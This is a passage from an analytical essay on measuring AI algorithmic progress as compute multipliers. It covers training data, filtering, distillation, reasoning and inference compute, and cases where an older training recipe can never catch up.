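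Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Millidge compares this to giving the same exam to a child whose parents have prepared it for exams since birth and a child raised in the jungle. The second child would do better at jungle skills, but nobody tests those. Similarly, Llama 2 would probably do better on a test about obscure forum posts from 2008, and Qwen3's data would then have a multiplier below 1.

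If developers choose training data to suit the benchmarks, a large multiplier partly reflects how closely the data matches the test. The model may have improved much less at everything else, though it's reasonable not to care about its performance on some things, such as forum posts from 2008.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds much of Millidge's case convincing. If methods improve tenfold each year, as Ho guesses, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their architectures don't look different enough to explain that. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on data. But Ho isn't sure better data can account for the gains, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found extremely fast progress.

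Millidge admits to arguing mostly from experience, not detailed evidence. The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 also doesn't hold compute fixed. Qwen3's dataset is larger as well as better, so some of its advantage comes from ordinary scaling. To test this, Millidge proposed training models with 2022 and 2025 recipes on data from each year, using the same compute, and bet that the data would make most of the difference.

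Patel and Han ran much the same test on a small scale, and data did make most of the difference. However, most of their datasets are selections from the same archive of web pages. They didn't study text written by paid experts or how well synthetic text works, so their experiment hardly tests Millidge's claim about data made to suit the benchmarks.

### Filters that stop helping

Selecting the best web pages probably helps less as compute grows. Mohri and colleagues took random samples of Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open datasets, and filtered the smallest sample in five ways. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often repeating the same text many times. Their aim was to find the lowest loss each version of the data could reach with any amount of compute, measured on three separate collections of cleaner text.

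In the smallest sample, which had 670 million tokens, using no filter went from the worst choice to the best as compute increased. Filtering clearly helped the smallest models. Those with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do as well on the unfiltered text as on four of the five filtered versions. After enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five.

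Mohri and colleagues also gave a 330-million-parameter model extra documents with the words in random order. After about 11 billion tokens of training, it did better than it had without them, except when the mixture had eight times as much shuffled text as real text. That model hadn't caught up by the end of the experiment. A model can learn something from shuffled text because a shuffled sentence about the capital of France, for example, still puts "France" near "Paris". Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can store such material separately from everything else, while in a small model it competes for space.

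At small budgets, a filter's multiplier over unfiltered text is above 1. It falls to 1 where the two loss curves cross, and below 1 after that. Once the unfiltered text gives a lower loss than the filtered text can ever reach, the multiplier is zero.

The crossing point depends on how much text is available. With a sample of 670 million tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the unfiltered text to beat the same model trained on moderately filtered text. It needed three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this to all Common Crawl text from before 2023, which is 240 trillion tokens. They predict that training on unfiltered text would win at about 1e30 FLOP, 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs.

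This is an extreme extrapolation, since the largest sample tested was 24,000 times smaller than the full collection. Two methods gave similar answers, but both use the same measured crossing points. One method assumes four passes through the text, in which case 1e30 FLOP would mean a model with about 170 trillion parameters by the six-operations rule.

So developers shouldn't stop filtering yet, and Mohri and colleagues still expect filtering to matter when compute is scarce. But developers who use the strictest filters run short of text much sooner. One well-known filter leaves about 3.8 trillion tokens of the full collection. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens. Reaching that total with the filtered text would take about eight passes, and earlier research found diminishing returns after about four.

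Forethought cites the filtering result as evidence that some improvements lose value as compute grows. Patel and Han warn that their data gains might matter less for larger models, so the 12.0 they measured at 1e19 FLOP is a poor estimate of the value of better data at 1e26 FLOP. But a filter can only remove text, so its falling value is weak evidence of how valuable new text from experts or other models would be.

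### Does the teacher's compute count?

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", which is usually larger. The student can learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token or, in a looser sense of "distillation", from text the teacher generates. Students seem to need little compute because people usually count only the student's own training run.

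An early example is DistilBERT, which Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, trained to imitate Google's language model BERT. It has 40% fewer parameters than BERT and scores 77.0 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, compared with BERT's 79.5. Epoch AI says that DistilBERT took only 3% of BERT's training compute. If we treat the two scores as roughly equal and leave out the teacher, the multiplier is

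100 / 3 = 33

But nobody could have trained this student without first training BERT. If we include the teacher, the multiplier is

100 / (100 + 3) = 0.97

DistilBERT then looks slightly less efficient than BERT. Even the figure of 33 may be too high, because BERT might have reached 77.0 with less than its full budget.

The 3% figure is doubtful because Sanh and colleagues don't report BERT's training compute. They trained DistilBERT on eight V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours, and compared this with RoBERTa, a later model that took 24,576 chip-hours. DistilBERT therefore took 2.9% as many chip-hours as RoBERTa, so the 3% may refer to RoBERTa instead of BERT. Using BERT's actual compute could change the 33 a lot, but it can't bring the second multiplier above 1. If the student takes a fraction s of the teacher's compute, the multiplier including the teacher is 1/(1 + s), which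 is always below 1.

DistilBERT also got some of BERT's training directly, because Sanh and colleagues started it with a copy of every second BERT layer. When they started it from random values instead, its GLUE score fell by 3.69 points.

One teacher can have many students, though. If n students share the teacher's compute equally, the multiplier becomes 1/(s + 1/n). With s = 0.03, this gives:

| Students sharing one teacher | Multiplier for each student |
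|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 25 |
| no limit | 33 |

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from experiments on models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. Even then, ordinary training always did at least as well once it had enough compute or data, and larger students needed more compute to reach that point. They also found that a better teacher sometimes produced a worse student, because the student couldn't imitate it well.

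When the teacher writes text for the student, that also takes compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models using about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. By the six-operations rule, training a student with 7 billion parameters on these takes about 1.7e20 FLOP. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, and R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so writing the examples takes about 3e20 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4e24 FLOP. The distillation took about 1.7e20 FLOP if we count only the student's training on the examples, 4.7e20 if we add writing them, and 4e24 if we also add training R1. None of these figures includes the original training of the Qwen model.

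The estimated saving also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 into Qwen2.5 reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA (difficult science questions), but by orders of magnitude on MATH (mathematics problems). The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. Across a broad range of benchmarks, Epoch AI tentatively estimates a several-fold saving, not counting the teacher.

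A company that already has access to a teacher can reasonably leave out the compute used to train it, since DeepSeek spent the same compute on R1 however many students learn from it. But anyone estimating the compute needed to reach a given ability from scratch should include it. Epoch AI also notes that distillation doesn't extend the frontier the way effective compute suggests. Suppose the largest model so far took 1e25 FLOP. A multiplier of 33 doesn't mean that another 1e25 run would perform like a 3.3e26 one, because there is no teacher that good to learn from.

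Text from human experts also costs money, which FLOP don't measure. Suppose a company spends $100 million on compute and $50 million on expert-written solutions, and gets a result that would otherwise have taken $300 million of compute. The compute multiplier is 3, but the company has only halved its costs.

### An endless supply of old data

Some improvements in data are scaling in the ordinary sense. For example, a larger dataset lets a developer spend more compute before repeating any text. Choosing or creating better text is a different kind of improvement. Describing it as a 12-fold increase in effective compute is more informative than saying that it helped, because the figure is the increase in compute that would have helped as much on a particular test. But this supports the sufficiency claim only if training on the old data with 12 times the compute would have reached the same score.

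At Patel and Han's scale it probably would have, or nearly, but it wouldn't near the frontier. By the 20-token rule, a run with 5e26 FLOP needs about 41 trillion tokens, or more than 4,500 passes through OpenWebText. Mohri and colleagues found that the loss could start rising again when models trained on the same text too many times, and they considered anything much beyond 120 passes unreliable.

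Millidge avoids this problem by supposing that one could train on "an infinite Llama2 dataset", so his reference recipe includes text that doesn't exist. Anyone running the old recipe at that scale would have to find trillions more tokens of the same kind, which takes work on data as well as more compute.

Even an unlimited supply of the old kind of text could replace better data only if it contained what a model learns from the better data. Random web pages include some mathematics and code, so a model trained on enough of them might eventually match Qwen3, though this would take an enormous amount of compute. A model trained only on weather reports would never match it, because weather reports don't include mathematics or code to learn from.

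## Can post-training and longer reasoning be counted as training compute?

The multipliers for architecture and data compare the compute used to train two models, and mostly leave out the compute used to run them. Since 2024, many of the largest gains have come from changes made after pre-training, the initial training on text, and some of these changes greatly increase the compute needed for every answer. Researchers can still calculate a compute multiplier for them, but its value depends on how much weight a FLOP used for answering gets relative to a FLOP used for training, and that depends on how many answers people want.

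After pre-training, developers use post-training to teach a model to follow instructions, use tools or solve problems step by step. Much of this is now reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. Models trained this way, called reasoning models, write a long chain of thought before they answer.

Inference compute is the compute a model uses to produce answers. An answer with 20 times as many tokens takes about 20 times as much of it.

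### Multipliers for prompts and tools

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) extended the multiplier to changes like these before reasoning models existed. For each enhancement, it estimated how many times more training compute the same kind of model would have needed to match the gain. The estimates came from published results in which a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one, not from new experiments, so many of them are lower bounds.

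| Enhancement | Multiplier | One-time compute, as a share of pre-training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | 1 to over 20, depending on the task | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | over 9 on several benchmarks | none | up to 10 times |
| Writing 100 solutions and choosing one with a trained "verifier" | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
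| Running a model inside a program that searches over many attempts | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Training on human demonstrations and preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, 1 on many other tasks | 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the multipliers they found were above 5, and many were above 20. The one-time cost was typically under 1% of the cost of pre-training, so they warned that rules based on the size of training runs would miss such improvements.

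The researchers had little confidence in their individual estimates. For Minerva, a Google model trained further on carefully cleaned scientific papers, they estimated a multiplier of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark when the model also took a majority vote over many answers. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high and attributed this to extrapolating with a straight line. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning relies on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it was, which inflated the multiplier. Newer models gave smaller gains. The researchers gave no figure for many agents, which browse the web or run code, because a plain language model can't do the task at all.

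### A factor of ten for reasoning

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied much the same method to the first reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They assumed that OpenAI's o1 was GPT-4o with added reasoning training, which they thought had probably increased training compute by less than 20%. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, used it to estimate how much training compute a GPT model would need to match o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's training compute. The resulting multiplier was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

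They repeated this with o3 and other versions of o1, and on two competition mathematics benchmarks, MATH and Mock AIME. They also compared two Anthropic models, treating Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The estimates ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. Ho and Berg suggest that this is plausibly a bigger gain than the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. But the comparison depends on scale, because the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted give the Transformer a multiplier in the hundreds or thousands at the compute of a large 2023 model.

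The gain also varies a lot between tasks. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a multiplier four times higher on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did no better than the models they came from on about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked. They showed little sign of a gain at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. Developers can most easily train models on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the gain on other work.

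The figure of 10 has two other problems. The later GPT models improved through better methods as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes all of the improvement to compute, which makes the multiplier for reasoning too low. Also, when a multiplier is very large, there may not be enough text for the equivalent pre-training run, as with the older datasets.

The most important omission is the compute used to generate answers. With extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning it on multiplied the number by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking each contributed about half of the gain, but they counted the initial two- to threefold increase in tokens as part of the training.

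In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord corrected for this by comparing the two Claude models at equal answer length. On MATH, the reasoning model scored 6 percentage points higher with the same number of tokens, and gained another 28 points from answers up to 30 times as long. Longer answers therefore account for 82% of the improvement on MATH, compared with 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on Mock AIME.

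These shares come from a single pair of models, and they depend on adding the training first and the extra tokens second. Ord acknowledges that the training taught the model to use such long chains of thought. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained little from 30 times as many tokens, most of the improvement needed both changes, and dividing the credit between them is as arbitrary as it was for the Transformer and the growth in compute.

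### How many answers?

Suppose a model took 1e25 FLOP to train and uses 1e15 FLOP per answer. A new reasoning method adds almost no training compute but multiplies the compute per answer by 20. Matching the resulting scores by pre-training alone would take 1e26 FLOP, so the usual multiplier is 10.

Now count the answers too. If the developer increases parameters and data in equal proportion, the model trained with 1e26 FLOP has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each of its answers costs 3.2e15 FLOP. To produce n answers, the two approaches need

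more pre-training: 1e26 + 3.2e15·n

longer reasoning: 1e25 + 2e16·n

Dividing the first total by the second gives a multiplier that includes both kinds of compute.

| Answers produced | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 |
| 100 million | 8.4 |
| 1 billion | 3.4 |
| 10 billion | 0.63 |
| no limit | 0.16 |

Using one extra FLOP on each of n answers adds n FLOP in total, so the rate for converting inference compute into training compute depends on the number of answers. The multiplier falls below 1 at about 5.4 billion answers. A service that produced 500 million answers a day would reach that number in 11 days, while someone who wanted the model to solve one important problem could still use a multiplier of 10.

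In the verifier example from the 2023 survey, a model with 6 billion parameters that wrote 100 solutions and rated each of them beat a model with 175 billion parameters that wrote one. By the six-operations rule, the small model took about 3e23 fewer FLOP to train, but each of its final answers took about seven times as much compute as the large model's. At 200 tokens per solution, this extra compute would cancel out the training savings after about 740 million questions.

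But users don't have to use long reasoning for every question. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, points out, more training improves every future answer, while extra inference improves only the current one but can be reserved for questions that need it. In the example above, suppose only a tenth of questions benefit from long reasoning and the model can tell which. The average answer then takes 2.9e15 FLOP, slightly less than the larger model's 3.2e15, and the reasoning method uses less total compute however many questions are answered.

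The 20-for-10 trade in the example is close to measured results. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to make up for it. The trade varied by task because larger models gained more from each token on long, hard tasks, while smaller ones gained more on easy tasks. MIRI also found that scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* estimates that the trade often works only within a few orders of magnitude.

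The best way to train a model also depends on how people will use it. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted scaling laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They let each model attempt a question several times, and gave smaller models more attempts so that all used the same inference compute. With inference compute held equal, the best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more text, than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. They then trained such models, which beat models trained by the usual rule.

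This is a problem for the multiplier as Davidson and colleagues defined it. They required the reference model to be trained as well as its compute allowed, but the best way to train it depends on whether it gets one attempt at a question or a hundred. Roberts and colleagues counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, so their result applies most directly where correct answers are easy to recognise.

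A developer can also move compute from inference to training. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* distinguishes inference at deployment, which serves users, from inference during training, in which a model works on tasks for a long time and the developer trains on its output. If the next model can give the same answers with less reasoning, the developer runs the long reasoning during training rather than for every answer. The new method's multiplier then depends much less on how many answers the model gives.

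### Larger answers and larger tasks

The exchange rate also depends on what counts as one answer. A model that uses 20 times as many tokens as its predecessor may be using more on the same question or doing a job that takes 20 times as long. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* reserves the term inference scaling for cases where the cost rises as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. By that definition, a model that does ten hours of human work for ten times what it costs to do one hour's work isn't an example of inference scaling, because the fraction stays the same.

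Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at about the same fraction of human cost, and so disagrees with Ord about how much the gains depend on unsustainable spending. The charts in its post use invented data, so the post is more a proposal for what to measure than a finding.

*More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides some evidence. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, it compares the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete the task with the time a skilled person would need. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, as Redwood Research's account would predict. But AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. These rise much faster than human time, which would make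 long tasks more expensive relative to a person's wages.

### Spending beyond the training budget

During training, a reasoning model uses up to some maximum amount of compute per task. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman 2026) distinguishes models that stop improving at about that amount from models that keep improving beyond it, which the essay calls "compute extrapolation". Suppose a model's longest chains of thought in training had 100,000 tokens. A user who lets it write a million tokens will get better performance than the model reached in training if it can extrapolate, and no improvement if it can't.

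Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek's R1 couldn't extrapolate. The 2025 paper *e3* found the same for most reasoning models of its time. It also found that a model can learn to extrapolate if it is trained to use its budget to test several hypotheses and check its work before committing to an answer. Tillman believes that AI companies began to master extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies don't publish how much compute their models use per task in training.

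A single very long training task shouldn't count as practice with long tasks, since a model learns little from one example. Tillman therefore sets the limit at the amount of compute per task, N, that covers 99% of training compute. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond N with the gains extrapolated from the curve below N, so a slope of 1 means the trend continues and a slope of 0 means no further gain.

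Suppose a reasoning model scores 60% at its training limit of 100,000 tokens, and each tenfold increase in tokens up to that limit added 10 points. The old recipe scores 40% with the same training compute and also gains 10 points from each tenfold increase in it. It would therefore need 100 times the training compute to reach 60%, so the reasoning model's multiplier at 100,000 tokens is 100. If the model can't extrapolate beyond the limit, the multiplier stays at 100 however many more tokens it uses. With a slope of 0.5, each further tenfold increase in tokens adds 5 points, so the model scores 70% with 10 million tokens and the multiplier is 1,000. With a slope of 1, it scores 80% with 10 million tokens and the multiplier is 10,000.

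If a model can't extrapolate, its developer could at least report a maximum multiplier and the inference budget at which the model reaches it. If a model keeps improving as the budget grows, the multiplier depends on how much inference the user is willing to pay for. Holding the inference budget equal for both recipes, as in Ord's comparison, partly solves this. But someone still has to choose the budget, and the old recipe may have no good way to use a large one.

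AISI's measurements show how much this choice can matter. AISI estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For frontier models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An estimate of yearly progress therefore needs a stated budget, as does a multiplier. More tokens don't always help, though. On a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

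### Is it efficiency at all?

One response is to leave these changes out of efficiency estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists training on human feedback, long reasoning, image handling, and tool use among changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. It treats them as important but separate from claims that training gets several times more efficient every year.

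InstructGPT shows why one might want to do this. Its multiplier of 3,900 at following instructions is the product of two lower bounds, 30 for the human demonstrations and 130 for the human preferences. Davidson and colleagues call the measure overly optimistic, because it uses human ratings and the training aimed directly at high ratings. InstructGPT showed no gain on many other language tasks. A plain language model is trained to continue text, so making it larger is a very indirect way to get it to follow instructions. The 3,900 figure mostly reflects that indirectness, and it would be strange to conclude that OpenAI had made training thousands of times more efficient.

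The case for excluding reasoning models from effective compute is weaker. GPT-4o could already do many of the tasks that o1 did better, and similar models had improved at those tasks with more pre-training. On benchmarks of those tasks, a multiplier with a stated inference budget is meaningful, even if it can't be combined with a multiplier for an optimizer.

If we leave out all these changes, effective compute no longer measures AI progress as a whole. It could grow slowly while models improved quickly, and "progress is scaling" would be a claim about pre-training only.

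The alternative is to treat reinforcement learning as another thing to scale, as Amodei did when he told Patel that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the time spent on it. On this view, the reasoning method was a new idea, but much of the progress since has come from giving it more compute.

Companies can scale up reinforcement learning substantially with little effect on total training compute. Ord notes that reinforcement learning began as such a small part of training that companies could increase it by a factor of 10 or 100 without doubling the total. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold, the total rises by only 9%. Someone who tracked only the total would credit nearly all of the resulting gain to better methods, even though the company had used the same method with ten times the compute.

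Scores may rise much more slowly with reinforcement learning compute than with inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes Ord's reading of two charts that OpenAI published for o1. Using a hundred times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, but using a hundred times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI is reluctant to draw strong conclusions from the charts because they have few points and OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis. Such curves may also level off.

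If reinforcement learning follows a scaling curve, that supports the causal claim for recent years, because models improved when companies used more compute to train them and to generate answers. It doesn't support the sufficiency claim, because the companies scaled a different recipe from the old one. It also means that growth in reinforcement learning compute will be harder to overlook as it continues, because once a company uses as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times larger.

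## What if no amount of compute would let the old method catch up?

If the reference recipe levels off below the new result, the compute multiplier is undefined. Gundlach and colleagues note this edge case in the appendix that defines multipliers, and credit the point to Erdil and Besiroglu. An improvement the old recipe can never match is a step-change gain. The sufficiency claim is false for such gains, and even the accounting claim fails because they have no compute equivalent.

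Estimates become strange well before catching up becomes impossible. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed to label 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly on the first guess halved every 7.7 months. For 84% accuracy it halved every 5.4 months, and for 88% every 0.67 months. The first rate is about a 3-fold reduction per year, and the last is about 250,000-fold.

Their fitted formula suggests why. It multiplies a compute term by a data term, and neither can exceed 1, so a limited dataset caps accuracy. With their coefficients, the methods of 2012 would level off at about 86% on the 1.28 million images AlexNet used. Reaching 88% would take nearly 30 times as many images, even with unlimited compute.

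### Two recipes with different floors

An invented example shows the whole process. Let x be training compute, measured in units of some base run, and suppose that

old loss = 2.0 + x^(-0.1)

new loss = 1.8 + x^(-0.1)

The new recipe is better by 0.2 at every amount of compute. To match a run of the new recipe that uses x units of compute, the old one needs (x^(-0.1) - 0.2)^(-10) units.

| Compute of the new run (x) | Its loss | Compute the old recipe needs | Multiplier |
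|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 2.43 | 4,500 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 2.20 | 10.7 million | 1,070 |
| 1 million | 2.05 | 8.1 trillion | 8.1 million |
| 10 million | just under 2.00 | no amount is enough | undefined |

The multiplier stops existing at x = 5^10, or about 9.8 million, where the new recipe reaches a loss of 2.0.

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year. At first the multiplier grows about 1.6-fold a year, but between x = 10,000 and x = 1 million it grows about 15-fold a year. An analyst tracking effective compute would see progress in methods accelerate sharply, even though nobody had come up with a new idea since the first day. In the twelfth year, effective compute could no longer measure the same improvement.

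If we start from a run of the old recipe instead, the multiplier always exists. The new recipe needs about 2,900 units to match an old run with 1 million, a multiplier of about 350. But this version only covers results that the old recipe reached, so it can't measure the new recipe's gains beyond them.

### Is it really a ceiling?

A recipe has a true ceiling if it can't reach the result at any scale. The best evidence for a ceiling is a theory that explains what the recipe can't represent, which is much stronger than a flat loss curve alone. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) gives an example using linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism that lets a Transformer combine information from different tokens. The model had to predict the average of two tokens, and the context determined which two. Its loss stopped falling after one or two layers,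 because linear attention can learn what such averages have in common but can't fully pick out the right tokens each time. This is a toy task, and the experiment varied depth, not total compute.

With a practical ceiling, by contrast, the old recipe would catch up eventually, but only with a computer that nobody can build today. If the base run in the example above took 1e18 FLOP, the new recipe's run at x = 1 million would take 1e24, and matching it with the old recipe would take 8e30. That is about 16,000 times the largest current training runs, by the figure Mohri and colleagues use. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would be within reach in seven years, so a practical ceiling holds only until a certain date. At x = 9 million, the old recipe would need about 7e45 FLOP, which is so far out of reach that the date hardly matters.

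The old method can also hit a practical ceiling when both methods have the same floor but the new one has a steeper scaling curve. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports a new recommendation model whose training exponent is 3.09 times the old one's. If the two curves started at the same point, the old model would need nearly two billion times as much compute to reach the loss that the new model reaches with a thousand times as much.

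Sometimes the old recipe only seems to have a ceiling because the test gives no partial credit. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if all of them are right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task less than once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Someone looking only at completed tasks might decide that the first model's recipe was hopeless, even though its accuracy per step was improving steadily.

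The comparison also depends on how many attempts each model gets. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested a 14-billion-parameter model on a planning task before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. With one attempt per problem, the original model solved 3.8% and the trained one 9.9%. With 1,024 attempts, they solved 34% and 51%. On some mathematics tests, the original model overtook the trained one when both had enough attempts.

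The first check is to try a finer measure, such as loss or partial credit. If the old method is still improving on that measure, we can estimate how much compute it would need to catch up and ask whether anyone could supply that much. If it has stopped improving on that measure too, across a wide range of compute and despite serious tuning, a true ceiling becomes plausible.

### Why finite runs can't settle it

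Most scaling studies assume that the old method could catch up with enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues use one irreducible loss, 1.9, for both LSTMs and Transformers, on the grounds that it is a property of the text. Both fitted curves therefore approach 1.9 as compute grows, so the results can't show either architecture levelling off at a higher loss. The assumption is only safe if each architecture could, with enough compute, learn everything that is predictable in the text. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* makes this point about its own shared irreducible loss. It explains that with six points per system over one order of magnitude of compute, fitting a separate irreducible loss to each system could absorb differences in slope and produce limits that aren't real.

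Gundlach and colleagues checked this by fitting the floor within a range of 1.3 to 2.2, and they got values close to 1.9 for all the models. This is weak evidence about the LSTM, though, because its loss at 1e17 FLOP was still about 4.8, almost 3 nats above the supposed floor.

The evidence is weak because LSTM curves with different floors can be nearly identical over a tenfold range of compute. The published LSTM curve has a floor of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.067. A curve with a floor of 2.7 and an exponent of 0.090 can match it exactly at 1e16 and 1e17 FLOP and differ by only 0.003 nats halfway between, which an experiment could easily miss. But on the fitted Transformer curve, a run with 1.3e22 FLOP reaches a loss of 2.66. The Transformer's multiplier at that point is about 3,600 if we use the first LSTM curve. If we use the second, there is no multiplier, because an LSTM with a floor of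 2.7 never reaches 2.66 with any amount of compute.

Cheng and colleagues found the same difficulty in reinforcement learning. They fitted two curves to each of two training runs, one that levels off and one that rises forever with the logarithm of compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. When they continued training to nearly twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the curve with no ceiling, while the run on mathematics and code began to level off.

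Progress can also speed up after a flat stretch. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, models that learned to process images from raw pixels improved slowly at first, and anyone who stopped training then might have concluded that they had reached their limit. Their loss later dropped sharply within a short span of training. In the middle layer that the paper examined, attention to the image tokens rose from 0.22 to 0.65 during the drop. The paper's tentative explanation is that the model doesn't attend to image tokens until they are useful, but they can't become useful until the model attends to them.

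Some researchers treat fitted limits cautiously. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) treats a fitted limit as measured only if the curve has nearly flattened, and would report only a lower bound if the curve were still rising. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) calls true limits "unobservable" and uses fitted limits only alongside measured performance.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

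Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to measure ceilings and efficiency separately. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one chip), mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps they tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the results with

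pass rate = R0 + (A - R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. A change that affects only Cmid and B leaves the ceiling the same and changes how much compute the model needs to approach it, so it has an ordinary multiplier. If a change raises A, the new method can reach scores that the old one never will.

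They first tested design choices one at a time, using about 4,000 GPU-hours per run. Then they combined the best ones in a recipe called ScaleRL and trained models with it for up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the longest run predicted the second half closely. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in A.

The largest reported change in the ceiling came from essentially a numerical fix. The software that generated answers and the software that trained on them calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using 32-bit numbers in the final layer of both raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function also raised it a lot. Other choices, such as how to normalize the rewards, mainly changed efficiency. The paper's abstract lists the system for generating answers and training at the same time among the choices that affect efficiency,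 but an appendix says it moves the ceiling.

Once they had ScaleRL, they could raise the ceiling further:

| Version | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (Cmid) |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| With longer answers | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| With larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| With a larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer answers make training slower at first, so their multiplier starts below 1. If both versions start from a pass rate of 0.3, the fitted curves meet at about 34,000 GPU-hours, where the multiplier is 1. Before 36,000 GPU-hours, the version with longer answers passes 0.610, the other version's ceiling, and the multiplier becomes undefined. A starting rate of 0.2 or 0.4 moves both points but leaves them within about 4% of each other. Over almost the whole range, a single multiplier would therefore make longer answers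 look like either a loss of efficiency or a gain too large to measure. The exact crossing point means little, because the 0.035 difference between the ceilings is not much larger than the error.

The ceilings also depend on the choice of formula. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, leaving out the earliest part, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the prediction to 0.74. Their own formula gave 0.645 both times, and the run did flatten out near 0.65. They could check the predictions against the second half of the run, but for most recipes nobody does the longer run needed for such a check.

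### Does better tuning remove the ceiling?

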